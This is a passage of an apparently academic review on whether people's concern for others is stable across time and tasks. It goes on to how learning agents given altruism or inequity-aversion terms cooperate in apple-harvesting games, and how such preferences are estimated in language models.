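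By the last session, almost everyone was taking everything, so there was little difference left by which to rank them. The researchers consider several possible explanations, including a fading wish to please the experimenter and moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave less well later. They cite an earlier experiment in which 129 economics students gave much less in a second dictator game seven months after the first.

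These results are hard to reconcile with the steady averages in Zurich. The number of sessions can't fully explain the difference, because most of the decline in Brosig-Koch's experiment had happened by the second session, and the Zurich students also came twice. Payment may have mattered, though this is only a guess. The Zurich students received a fixed sum plus the earnings from three randomly chosen decisions, while Brosig-Koch and colleagues paid for every game and offered no fee for turning up, so a generous student gave up money every time. Thirty-five students is a small sample, but the decline was far too large and consistent to be chance.

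In the Swiss study, selfishness was also more common in the later year among people tested only once, so repetition is not the main reason it increased. Fehr and colleagues found that about 17% of those tested only in 2017 were selfish, compared with 24% of those tested only in 2020. They stress that the distribution of types is stable, and the same three types did appear in every group. But the selfish share rose by six or seven percentage points in both comparisons, which is a large increase from a starting share of 10% or 17%.

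Hard times may have a similar effect. *How Did Distributional Preferences Change During the Great Recession?* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2015) compared students who divided money during the boom with others who did so during the recession. The later students were more selfish and cared more about the total relative to equality. Because the two groups contained different people, the study can show a change in average concern for others but not whether the people who were most selfish in the boom were still the most selfish in the recession.

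### From one task to another

A retest with the same questions is a fairly easy test for every view to pass, because the options, the wording and usually the norms stay the same. Even someone who responds only to wording will answer the same way three years later. Comparing a person's choices across different tasks is a harder test.

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) found that people who were generous or cooperative in one game tended to be so in others. They concluded that people have a general and lasting inclination to make sacrifices to benefit others, which they named the "cooperative phenotype". The study covered five games played 124 days apart, according to Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019) in *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*.

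Hedegaard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from online experiments with a broad sample of Danes, spread over more than a year. They used Kerschbamer's test to measure how each person weighed another's payoff when ahead and when behind. People who were willing to pay to help someone with less were more likely to repay trust in a trust game and contributed more in a public goods game. These preferences predicted behaviour better than any of 21 other characteristics, including personality, cognitive ability and social background. A standard dictator game predicted behaviour poorly, although many studies use a single dictator choice as their only measure of generosity.

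The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), who had the same people play four games. They estimated each person's aversion to being behind from responses in an ultimatum game, and aversion to being ahead from a modified dictator game. They then used both estimates in Fehr and Schmidt's model to predict behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. The model predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but each individual's behaviour less well.

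A model can easily predict how many people in a group will cooperate but be wrong about which ones. Suppose that, judging by their choices in the dictator game, 40 people out of 100 put enough weight on others' payoffs to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and that 40 people do cooperate. If the two groups of 40 are unrelated, only about 16 people will be in both. The model is then right about those 16 and about 36 of the non-cooperators, or 52 people out of 100, which is hardly better than guessing.

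This weakens the strongest argument for fixed weights, which is Fehr and Schmidt's success in predicting behavior in other games from ultimatum bargaining. Different people played those games, so the success doesn't show that any individual's weight stayed the same across games.

Some of the failures at the individual level have a simpler cause. Blanco and her co-authors did not ask players what they expected others to contribute, so they could not tell a selfish player from a fair-minded one who expected the others to contribute nothing. Hedegaard and colleagues did ask, which may be one reason their predictions worked better. They also cite a study by Teyssier in which inequity aversion explained contributions when players moved one after the other, so that later players could see what earlier ones had contributed, but not when everyone moved at the same time and had to guess.

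Expectations can also hide generosity in repeated games. Hedegaard and colleagues describe work by Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand in which dictator giving was related to cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma only when the payoffs gave selfish players no good reason to cooperate. When cooperating earns more in the long run, selfish and generous people act the same way, so little can be inferred about their motives from their choices.

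### Several kinds of concern

In *Econographics*, Chapman and co-authors (2018) took eight measures of social preferences from a large sample of Americans. The measures fell into three nearly unrelated clusters: generosity, trust and repaying trust; punishment; and dislike of unequal payoffs.

This finding is compatible with a general cooperative disposition, although the two seem to conflict. In all the games that Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found to be related, people can give up something so that somebody else gets more, and these tasks belong to Chapman's first cluster. They also found that cooperation was unrelated to punishing people who break norms. A person's generosity can therefore be consistent across many games and still predict almost nothing about whether they will reject a low offer.

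Other studies show the same separation. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (Capraro, 2018) cites an experiment by Brañas-Garza and co-authors in which some people rejected low ultimatum offers but gave nothing as dictators. Valuing equality can't explain these rejections, because people who valued it would have shared when dividing the money themselves. The people who rejected low offers may want to be better off than the other player, or at least not worse off. Hedegaard and colleagues also found that people's attitudes when ahead were unrelated to their attitudes when behind.

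That last finding conflicts with Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that nobody minds being ahead more than they mind being behind. Under this assumption, anyone who gives generously to people who have less must also resent people who have more. But the strong altruists in Zurich would pay 19 cents to give another dollar to someone who already had more than they did. A theory of fixed concern therefore needs at least separate weights for being ahead and being behind that can vary independently, and perhaps a third for punishment.

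The theory predicts new choices reasonably well when each type of person has separate weights. Fehr and colleagues estimated a pair of weights for each of their three types from sets of options that included an equal split, then predicted choices from sets where one person was always ahead. They predicted the exact option, out of seven, between 67% and 73% of the time, compared with between 49% and 65% when they used one pair of weights for everybody. A machine-learning method that reproduced at least 97% of the choices it had been trained on predicted only 28% to 33% of the new ones correctly. It had probably learned that some people pick the middle option, but not that they do so because it is equal. When no option is equal, a person who dislikes inequality chooses an option at one end of the scale.

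These predictions still concern the same kind of task, in which nobody has done anything to deserve kindness or punishment. Bruhin and colleagues also used their types to predict behaviour in ten trust games. The first player could either take 600 points for each of them or trust the second player with 1,200. The second player then either kept all 1,200 or gave up between 0 and 900 points, depending on the game, so that the first player got 900.

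Personality, cognitive skills and demographic characteristics explained 6% of the variation in whether second players repaid trust. Adding the predictions based on types raised this to 35%. Part of that increase doesn't reflect differences between people, because the predictions also included the cost of repaying trust, and nearly everyone repays less often when it costs more. Still, the strong altruists were by far the most trustworthy, as predicted.

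The students who disliked being behind often repaid trust when the cost was low or moderate, although their weights implied that they almost never would. Both groups of altruists paid to punish another player for an unkind choice, which their weights implied they would never do. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that this happened because kindness and unkindness are more obvious in some games than in others. If so, a readiness to respond to kindness carries over between games, but its effects depend on how kind an action looks.

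Following norms does not carry over to every task either. In Capraro and Rand's trade-off game, some people choose whichever option the experimenter has labelled "nice". These people also gave more as dictators and cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. Capraro expected this choice to predict behaviour in the ultimatum game too, since 92% of the people he asked said that offering half was morally right. But it was unrelated to what people offered or rejected. People who care a lot about doing the right thing in one game apparently do not always act on that concern in another, even when almost everyone agrees about what is right.

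### Outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, tested whether people's choices in these games predict what they do elsewhere. They had the same people play several games, observed their behaviour in the field, and asked about their past behaviour. Choices in the games poorly explained both the field behaviour and the reported past behaviour.

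Other studies have found a connection between behaviour in the laboratory and in the field. Bruhin and colleagues cite such correlations for trust, charitable giving and contributions to public goods. In one of these studies, by Fehr and Leibbrandt, fishermen who contributed more in a public goods experiment did less to deplete the fishing grounds they shared. Kerschbamer and Müller (2019) list further studies that link measured social preferences to charitable donations and to how honestly experts treat customers who can't judge what they need. Such a list can overstate the connection, because studies that find none are harder to publish. A study like Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's, which compares many games with many behaviours in the same people, is less prone to this problem.

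Measurement noise alone would make the connection between games and daily life look weak. Whether someone helps a stranger on a given day depends on whether they are in a hurry, so a single act is a very unreliable measure of how helpful they are. Suppose the real correlation between concern in a game and concern in daily life is 0.6, the game has a reliability of 0.7, and the single act has a reliability of 0.3. The formula above gives an observed correlation of $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.27, so the game would explain less than 8% of the variation in who helps. Researchers would do better to compare games with a person's behaviour over many occasions.

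The successful studies also tend to use a game that resembles the situation outside the laboratory. A public goods game is a good model of both a shared fishing ground and the Orma's collections for a school.

### How the three views fared

It helps to split a person's generosity in a particular situation into three parts:

$$g_{is} = a_i + b_s + d_{is}.$$

Here $a_i$ is how generous person $i$ generally is, $b_s$ is how much situation $s$ raises or lowers everyone's generosity, and $d_{is}$ is the effect specific to that person in that situation. People's generosity rank is stable across situations if $a_i$ varies much more between people than $d_{is}$ does. Their levels of generosity are stable only if $b_s$ is also small.

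Under the strict version of the fixed-preference view, only $a_i$ matters once we allow for what each choice costs and what the players expect of each other. The retests support this view on rank, since people's order changes little over the years, and even less after correcting for noise. But levels fell sharply in Brosig-Koch and her colleagues' sessions in Magdeburg, and the selfish share grew in Switzerland, so $b_s$ can change even when the task stays the same. Chapman's results across tasks contradict the idea of a single $a_i$ for all kinds of concern.

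Capraro and colleagues expect $b_s$ to be large, and List's experiment with the option to take supports this. Their formula allows some people to care more than others about how an action sounds, so stable ranks in a retest are not evidence against them. But their view does not explain why generosity, punishment and dislike of inequality should be separate traits, or why weights estimated from one set of payoffs predict choices from another.

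If people's motives are stable but the behavior they produce depends on context, $d_{is}$ should follow a pattern, because someone who strongly wants to repay kindness will stand out only where there is kindness to repay. The separate clusters fit this well, and so do the altruists who punished unkind players. The lack of a relationship between the "nice" label and behavior in the ultimatum game fits less well, unless a theorist adds another motive. Researchers could limit such additions by measuring each motive once and then retesting the same people with different options and wording, instead of asking them the same questions again.

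## AI agents trained with a fixed concern for others

Economists estimate how much weight a person puts on other people's payoffs, and the estimates are noisy. An engineer building an AI agent can choose the weight and keep it the same in every situation. Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to collect more total reward.

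When several agents learn in the same environment, the engineer can add a social term to what each one tries to maximise:

$$u_i = r_i + F_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward, such as 1 for eating an apple, and $F_i$ depends on how the other agents are doing. $r_i$ corresponds to a payoff and $u_i$ to utility. If $F_i$ is the sum of the others' rewards times an altruism weight, the formula for $u_i$ is the same as Ledyard's.

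### Inequity aversion in two apple games

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave learning agents a dislike of unequal payoffs, based on Fehr and Schmidt's model. Groups of five agents moved around a small grid, and each agent earned 1 point for every apple it ate. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, but cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent could also give up 1 point to take 50 from another.

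Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs at a single moment, whereas these agents eat at different times. Hughes and colleagues therefore kept a running total for each agent, in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

The product $\gamma\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the total carried over from one step to the next. At every step, an agent lost reward in proportion to how far its total was behind the others' totals, with weight $A$, or ahead of them, with weight $B$.

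Agents without a social term did badly in both games. In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead solved the problem. An agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. In the successful groups, two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Aversion to being behind did not help, because fining a free rider does little to make cleaning attractive.

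In Harvest, by contrast, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, while aversion to being behind helped a lot, even if just one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the ones who ate too much, and they learned to eat less. While they were learning, the group lost much of its reward to fines.

The best weights were $A = 5$ and $B = 0.05$, which are very different from the estimates for people. The two sets are on different scales, though, because the agents incur the penalty again at every step until the gap fades. If a running total keeps 95% of its value at each step, a lead of one apple reduces the agent's reward by $0.05 \times 20$, or one apple, by the time the lead has faded. An engineer therefore can't use a weight measured in an ultimatum game directly in a learning agent.

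The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delivered the penalty late. Agents find it hard to learn that eating an apple now leads to an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, and a prompt penalty gives them an earlier signal. Some of the improvement therefore came from making the game easier to learn, which would not help an agent that already understood the consequences.

### Populations with different targets

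Hughes and colleagues usually gave the same preferences to every agent whose preferences they changed. People differ, and McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents should too. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own. It describes a division of rewards as an angle:

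$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right).$$

Each agent had a target angle, which described how reward should be divided between it and the others. At 0°, the agent gets all the reward, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° it gets none. Each agent lost reward in proportion to the difference between the actual angle and its target.

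They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest called HarvestPatch. Every agent in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Population | Target | HarvestPatch: total reward | Equality | Cleanup: total reward | Equality |
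|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° on average | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° on average | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° on average | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists earned a high total reward, but most of it went to a few agents. Although every agent wanted the others to have the apples, some agents had to eat them, so most learned to do the work while a few learned to eat. The median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 versus 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 versus 4.2 in Cleanup).

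McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed population's success there may come from its average target rather than from the mixture. The two kinds of population share only one average target, 45°, where the difference between them is small. Among the mixed populations, more variety was associated with a higher median reward in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

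The target angle also doesn't account for how much there is to share. An agent with a target of 45° receives no penalty whether everyone has one apple or a hundred. This may be why populations with that target earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

### Looking ahead, and guessing what others get

A running total of past rewards can make an agent that cleans look worse off than it is, because the apples its cleaning made possible have not grown yet. Two newer designs also count expected future rewards.

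Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combined altruism and fairness in one term in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which they posted only in July 2026. They used the formula that Andreoni and Miller fitted to students' choices, in which $a$ is the weight on the agent's own reward and $k$ sets the trade-off between equality and the total reward. They applied it to the rewards each agent would go on to collect, not those it already had.

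They tested pairs of agents in Cleanup, with a cleaning tool that failed half the time. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for agents that were selfish or maximised the average reward. The pairs earned 0.31 per step, against 0.18 for average-reward maximisers, 0.14 for inequity-averse agents and 0.12 for selfish agents. In Harvest, the pairs earned 0.72, average-reward maximisers 0.58, selfish agents 0.49 and inequity-averse agents 0.43, but these figures come from a single random seed, so the order could easily change.

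When Wei and colleagues varied the parameters separately in Cleanup, lowering $a$ made the agents clean more. Lowering $k$ made them share the cleaning and the apples more evenly, without increasing the total amount of cleaning. The best $a$ was 0.3 in both games, so each agent valued its partner's reward more than twice as much as its own when the two rewards were equal. Even Andreoni and Miller's nearly utilitarian students had a higher $a$, 0.58. The best $k$ was 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest.

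All of these agents can observe exactly how much reward the others receive, which they usually could not do outside a simulation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed that information in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate another agent's reward from what that agent sees and does. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple earns it a reward of 1 infers that another agent eating an apple also earns 1. During training, each agent still needs access to what the others observe, which would be hard to get from a stranger's robot.

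They compared several social terms, each with true and with estimated rewards, and trained every chosen design eight times. In Escape Room, every agent at the door earns 10 if at least three of the five agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The group can earn at most 17. Selfish agents earned about zero, while inequity-averse agents earned the full 17 with either true or estimated rewards. Results were less consistent in Clean Up, with five agents, and Commons Harvest, with seven.

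| Social term | Clean Up: group | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: group | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Altruism, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Altruism, estimated rewards | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

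Altruistic agents with true rewards produced the most in Clean Up, but the poorest agent got nothing. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

The inequity-averse agents that used estimated rewards probably did better than those that used true rewards because they also looked ahead to future rewards, while the others looked only at past ones. But looking ahead doesn't always help. When Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see only the area around it, looking ahead made inequity-averse agents stop cooperating, whether they used estimated or true rewards.

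In Commons Harvest, agents that disliked being behind and knew the true rewards tended to stop harvesting or to fire penalties at one another. They lost 1,935 on average, but the amount varied enormously between runs. The poorest agent's best result, 31, came in a control group whose agents ignored the others and only had their own reward rescaled. A good outcome in that game is therefore weak evidence that a social term is working.

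### Language models trained on a utility function

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a fixed utility function. Before any extra training, the model cooperated as first mover in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's choice, compared with 30% for people. Its cooperation rate hardly changed with the payoffs, and instructions to be selfish or moral did not make its choices respond consistently to the payoffs.

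So they trained it further on worked examples of this game, each showing the payoffs, the calculation and the best choice. One version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The other learned a "Kantian" utility:

$$U_i = (1-\kappa)\,\pi_i(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi_i(x, x).$$

Here $x$ is the agent's own strategy and $y$ is the strategy it expects from the other player. The second part is the payoff the agent would get if the other player also used $x$. Lu and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.5. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, defecting earns the agent 1 more whatever the other player does, but the agent earns 2 less when both defect than when both cooperate. The agent therefore cooperates when $2\kappa$ is at least $1 - \kappa$, which means $\kappa$ must be at least 1/3.

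The formula doesn't include the other player's payoff, so the agent has no social preference in the strict sense. It can still behave as if it had one, because judging an action by what would happen if both players took it often leads to the same choice as concern for the other player would.

Training on a small set of examples from one game also changed how the model played trust games, ultimatum games, and a pricing game between two sellers. When the pricing prompt stressed competition, the selfish version charged the Nash price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, and the Kantian version charged much less. When the prompt hinted at collusion, the original GPT-4o charged the most, followed by the selfish version and then the Kantian one, all above the Nash price.

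The formula doesn't predict these low prices. If both sellers charged the same price, each would earn most at the monopoly price. An agent that expects its rival to charge the Nash price, but gives half its weight to what it would earn if both charged the same price, should therefore charge more than the Nash price, not less. Lu and colleagues evidently changed the model's behaviour in a consistent direction, but it is less clear whether they installed the utility function. The model may instead have picked up a broader idea of what a moral seller would do.

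### How a nearly shared goal ends at zero

Even if training works perfectly and each agent maximises exactly the function its designer chose, the result can still be terrible. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with an example in which two agents jointly provide a service. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7. Its payoff is the lower of the two qualities, plus a bonus of 4 if its own choice was the lower one, or 2 if the choices were equal.

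If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. If one drops to 6, it gets 6 plus the whole bonus, for a total of 10, while its partner gets only 6. The partner then does better by dropping to 5, and so on until both reach 0, where neither can go lower and each gets 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that adding more quality levels would make the agents' goals agree almost perfectly with the public's. With levels from 0 to 7,000 and the same bonus, the agents would care very little about the bonus by comparison, but they would still end at 0.

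Now give each agent an altruism weight $w$ on the other's payoff. When both choose quality $q$, each gets $q + 2$. An agent that undercuts by one level gets $q + 3$, and its partner gets $q - 1$. It gains 1 and costs its partner 3, so undercutting stops paying when

$$3w \geq 1, \quad\text{or}\quad w \geq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

This threshold is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma because the trade-off between the player's own payoff and the partner's is the same. A player who undercuts by two levels gains nothing and lowers the partner's payoff by 4, so it is never worth doing for an altruist.

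An agent does not gain by raising quality alone either. It loses 2 and its partner gains 2, which the agent counts as a net loss for any $w$ below 1. For the same reason, an agent that has chosen higher quality than its partner does better by lowering its choice to match. A pure-strategy equilibrium is a pair of definite choices that neither agent gains by changing alone. When $w$ is below 1/3, the only such equilibrium is therefore zero and zero. When $w$ is between 1/3 and 1, every pair of equal choices is an equilibrium, including 7 and 7, but zero and zero remains one too.

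The agents' final choices then depend on where they start. For example, if two agents with $w = 0.4$ each at first expect the other to choose any of the eight levels with equal probability, each does best by choosing 6, and they stay there. If they instead learned the game as selfish agents and received the altruism weight afterwards, they start at zero and stay there.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives a similar result. An agent that undercuts by one level is ahead by 4, so undercutting no longer raises its utility once $B$ reaches 1/4, and every equal level is again an equilibrium. The Kantian utility does better, because with $\kappa = 0.6$ the only equilibria are 6 and 7. An agent at zero would rather choose 7, since the payoff if both did so is much higher. But this agent would also choose 7 against a partner that always chose zero, and would get nothing while the partner got 4.

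### Weights that fall short in the next game

The threshold of 1/3 belongs to this one game. With a bonus of $b$ instead of 4, undercutting by one level gains $b/2 - 1$ and costs the partner $b/2 + 1$, so the threshold becomes

$$w = \frac{b-2}{b+2}.$$

A designer who tests agents with a bonus of 4 might choose $w = 0.4$ to leave a small margin. If the bonus rises to 5, the threshold rises to 3/7, or about 0.43, and the best outcome the agents can sustain falls from 7 to 0, so altruism slightly below the threshold can do no good. The threshold also rises, to 0.6, if the bonus stays at 4 but the agents can choose quality in half-points.

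Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found a similarly sharp change in agents that learn. Each agent kept part of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The researchers first trained the agents to be selfish, then increased the shared part step by step. In one game with seven agents, the group earned an average of 295 when another agent's reward counted one third as much as an agent's own, and 540 when it counted two fifths as much. The agents had also trained for longer by then, but training them further with a larger shared part did not raise the total again.

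These agents escaped their selfish habits, unlike a pair stuck at zero in the quality game. A designer has some reason to expect such an escape when one agent's restraint or effort does some good by itself, and much less reason when nothing improves until all the agents change at once.

The weight an engineer needs to put on others' payoffs can change within a game. Willis and colleagues describe a public fund that multiplies the first part of each contribution by more than the rest. Suppose five players contribute, and the fund multiplies the first part by 4 and the rest by 2, then divides the total equally. Each dollar in the first part costs the contributor 20 cents and gives the others $3.20 in total, so a weight of about 0.06 is enough. Each dollar after that costs 60 cents and gives the others $1.60, which requires a weight of 0.375. The weight needed also depends on group size. In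 their Commons Harvest experiments, agents that put no weight on others' payoffs preserved the apples in groups of two to four but destroyed them in groups of five to seven.

Researchers tuned the settings of all the other apple-game agents to each game. McKee and colleagues chose a weight twice as large for HarvestPatch as for Cleanup, and Wei and colleagues changed $k$ between games. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their weights for each game and group size. In Escape Room, 7 of their 16 designs reached the best outcome with two agents, but only two or three did with five or more. The reported successes therefore show that some fixed weight works in each game, but they don't show that one weight works in all of them.

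Terms that compare agents' payoffs have a further problem when the agents are not alike. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one of the two suspects has a previous conviction and so gets five extra years whatever happens. Each cell gives both suspects' years in prison, with the first-time offender's first.

| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
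|---|---|---|
| **First-time offender cooperates** | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **First-time offender defects** | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

The repeat offender is behind in every outcome. Defecting saves them a year and narrows the gap by three years, so aversion to being behind gives them another reason to defect. The first-time offender is always ahead, and with $B$ above 1/3 cooperates whatever the other does. Inequity aversion then leads to three years for the first-time offender and five for the repeat offender, a total of eight, compared with seven under mutual cooperation. With a simple altruism weight above 1/2, both suspects cooperate, because cooperating adds one year to a suspect's own sentence and takes two years off the other's.

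Demir and colleagues suggest measuring each agent's reward relative to its own range, from the worst it has received to the best. On that scale, the two suspects are equal when both cooperate. Their agents learned to cooperate faster with this and related corrections than with the original terms. But the correction removes the five extra years from the comparison. If the difference between two agents is unfair, an agent trained this way has no reason to make up for it.

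### Selfish partners

Most of the agents described so far had partners that also cared about others' rewards in some way. An agent that works with strangers can't count on that. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with an altruism weight above 1/3 always cooperates with a selfish partner and gets 0 while the partner gets 4, so the partner has no reason to stop defecting. In the quality game, an altruist with a weight below 1 lowers its quality to match its partner's, so it is not exploited for long, but one selfish agent is enough to bring both to zero.

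Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their "guilty agents", which dislike being ahead, "are quite exploitable". In Cleanup, the group succeeded only when these agents made up a large share of it. Agents that dislike being behind are better protected because they fine free riders, and in Harvest one such agent was enough for the group to succeed. But the same dislike probably produced the ruinous exchanges of penalties in Commons Harvest. Wei and colleagues' agents avoid that danger because they rarely punish anyone, but the researchers list this as a limitation because punishment helps people sustain cooperation.

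An altruist can also lose out when none of its partners is selfish. Mohamed and colleagues' altruists with true rewards all had the same social term, and in Clean Up the poorest still got nothing. If the agents act for different people, a high group total does not compensate the person whose agent did the cleaning.

### What success in training shows about people

Hughes and colleagues hope that their results "help explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist" among people. The results do show that inequity aversion can be enough for cooperation in a world with space, time and delayed consequences, which Fehr and Schmidt's calculations could not show. They also suggest that dislike of being ahead should matter most when someone has to provide a shared good, and dislike of being behind when everyone has to refrain from using one up. Researchers could test both predictions in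 people.

They also built small versions of the dictator game, in which an agent could press a button to give another agent apples or take them away. Selfish agents never pressed it. Agents that disliked being ahead gave apples away even when doing so reduced their own reward, and agents that disliked being behind destroyed a richer agent's apples. This confirms that the social term works as intended, but any agent that maximises such a term should behave this way, so the result isn't evidence about whether people who give have the same term.

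Cooperation in the larger games also does not show which kind of concern for others the agents had. Altruism and inequity aversion both led agents to the best outcome in Escape Room. The researchers chose the weights on these concerns because they produced cooperation, not because they matched people's choices. The agents also needed up to several million steps of practice, whereas many people cooperate the first time they play.

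The agents would also fail to reproduce some of the behaviour that makes people's concern for others hard to explain. An agent with a fixed social term ranks outcomes by who gets what. If it has learned its task well, it can't give money away when its only choices are to give or keep, and then neither give nor take when it could also take some, as some of List's dictators apparently would. To test whether people work like these agents, researchers would have to change the options or the wording while keeping the rewards the same, and compare how people and agents respond.

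## Whether language-model agents have a stable concern for others

In the apple games, an engineer chose the number that sets how much each agent values the others' rewards. A language model has no such number in its code. It learns from human writing and from its developer's later training, and if it puts any weight on others' payoffs, researchers have to infer that weight from its choices, as economists do with people.

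Early studies tested language models with economists' experiments. In 2023 the economist John Horton gave GPT-3 some of Charness and Rabin's choices between two ways of dividing money, and found that a sentence telling the model what to care about changed its choices. A year later, Lorè and Heydari reported that models' choices also shift with the description of the task, in some of the ways that people's do. Neither study establishes whether a model has a concern for others that stays the same when the task, the instructions or the description changes.

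### Separating what a model wants from how it goes wrong

Abels and colleagues measured that concern in two ways, with simple elicitation tasks and with games, and compared the answers. They assume that a model values an outcome according to

$$U = M\,[(1-p)\,\pi_i + p\,\pi_j] - Q\,|\pi_i - \pi_j| + G\,E, \qquad M + |Q| + G = 1.$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the model's own payoff, $\pi_j$ is its partner's, and $E$ is an environmental result, such as how much of a shared stock remains. $M$ is the weight on money, $Q$ is the weight on the payoff gap (negative if the model prefers inequality), and $G$ is the weight on the environment. The share of $M$ that goes to the partner's payoff is $p$, which is 0 if only the model's own payoff counts and 1 if only the partner's does.

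A share of $p$ corresponds to an altruism weight of $p/(1-p)$, the measure used for people. At a share of one half, the model therefore values its partner's token as much as its own. Cooperating in the first prisoner's dilemma requires an altruism weight of 1/3, which corresponds to a share of 1/4. Without the environment, the formula is a version of Charness and Rabin's that leaves out reciprocity.

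These weights are hard to estimate from games because a selfish player who plans ahead can look like an altruist. Suppose each token a model contributes returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner, and the partner copies the model's contribution from the previous round. The model loses 0.4 tokens now by contributing one, but gains 0.8 in the next round, when the partner contributes a token in turn. A selfish model that looks ahead therefore contributes everything until the last round, although it would contribute nothing if it considered only the current round.

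Abels and colleagues therefore estimate a model's decision habits together with its preferences. These habits are how reliably it picks the best option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it picks at random. Leaving out planning and repetition, the probability that a model takes action $x$, out of eleven, is

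$$P(x) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta q(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\beta q(x')}} + \frac{\epsilon}{11},$$

where $q(x)$ is the value of the action under the model's preferences, $\beta$ is how closely its choices follow those values, and $\epsilon$ is the chance of a random pick. The researchers look for the weights and habits that make the observed choices most probable. They accept that this can't separate preferences from habits completely, because a small contribution can come from either.

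Each of the three games lasts one to five rounds, and each player gets ten new tokens every round. The first is a two-player public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk game, the players may lose some or all of what they kept if their contributions fall short of a threshold. If the loss has probability $r$ and destroys a fraction $\ell$ of what a player kept, a selfish player gains by covering a shortfall of $d$ tokens only when $d < 10r\ell$. A selfish player would therefore cover a shortfall of up to eight tokens when there is a 90% chance of losing everything, but not even one token when there is a 10% chance of losing a quarter. The third is a common-pool game, in which both players draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much.

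The partner in each game is a script, and the prompt states the script's rule, so the model does not have to predict what its partner will do. For each game, Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios with different payoffs, starting gaps and environmental stakes. In some public goods scenarios, contributing harms the environment, so concern for the partner and concern for the environment should lead to opposite choices.

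The 15 elicitation tasks involve no strategy and contain 220 menus of options. Six tasks concern money for another person, and include the choices that Bruhin and colleagues, Kerschbamer, and Fisman and colleagues had given to people. The other nine concern the environment, for example a choice between keeping tokens and retiring carbon permits.

Abels and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which are small enough for researchers to run on their own machines. None is among the strongest current models.

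### Equal concern in the tasks, almost none in the games

When the prompt gave no instructions about what to value, all three models weighted their own and their partner's money about equally in the elicitation tasks. But in every game, the partner's share was close to zero.

This difference is about as large as the formula allows short of self-sacrifice. A contributed token always raises the total payoff in these games. In a public goods scenario with equal returns for both players and no environmental stakes, a model with the concern it showed in the elicitation tasks should therefore contribute all ten tokens, while a model with the concern inferred from the games should contribute nothing unless contributing raises its own payoff later.

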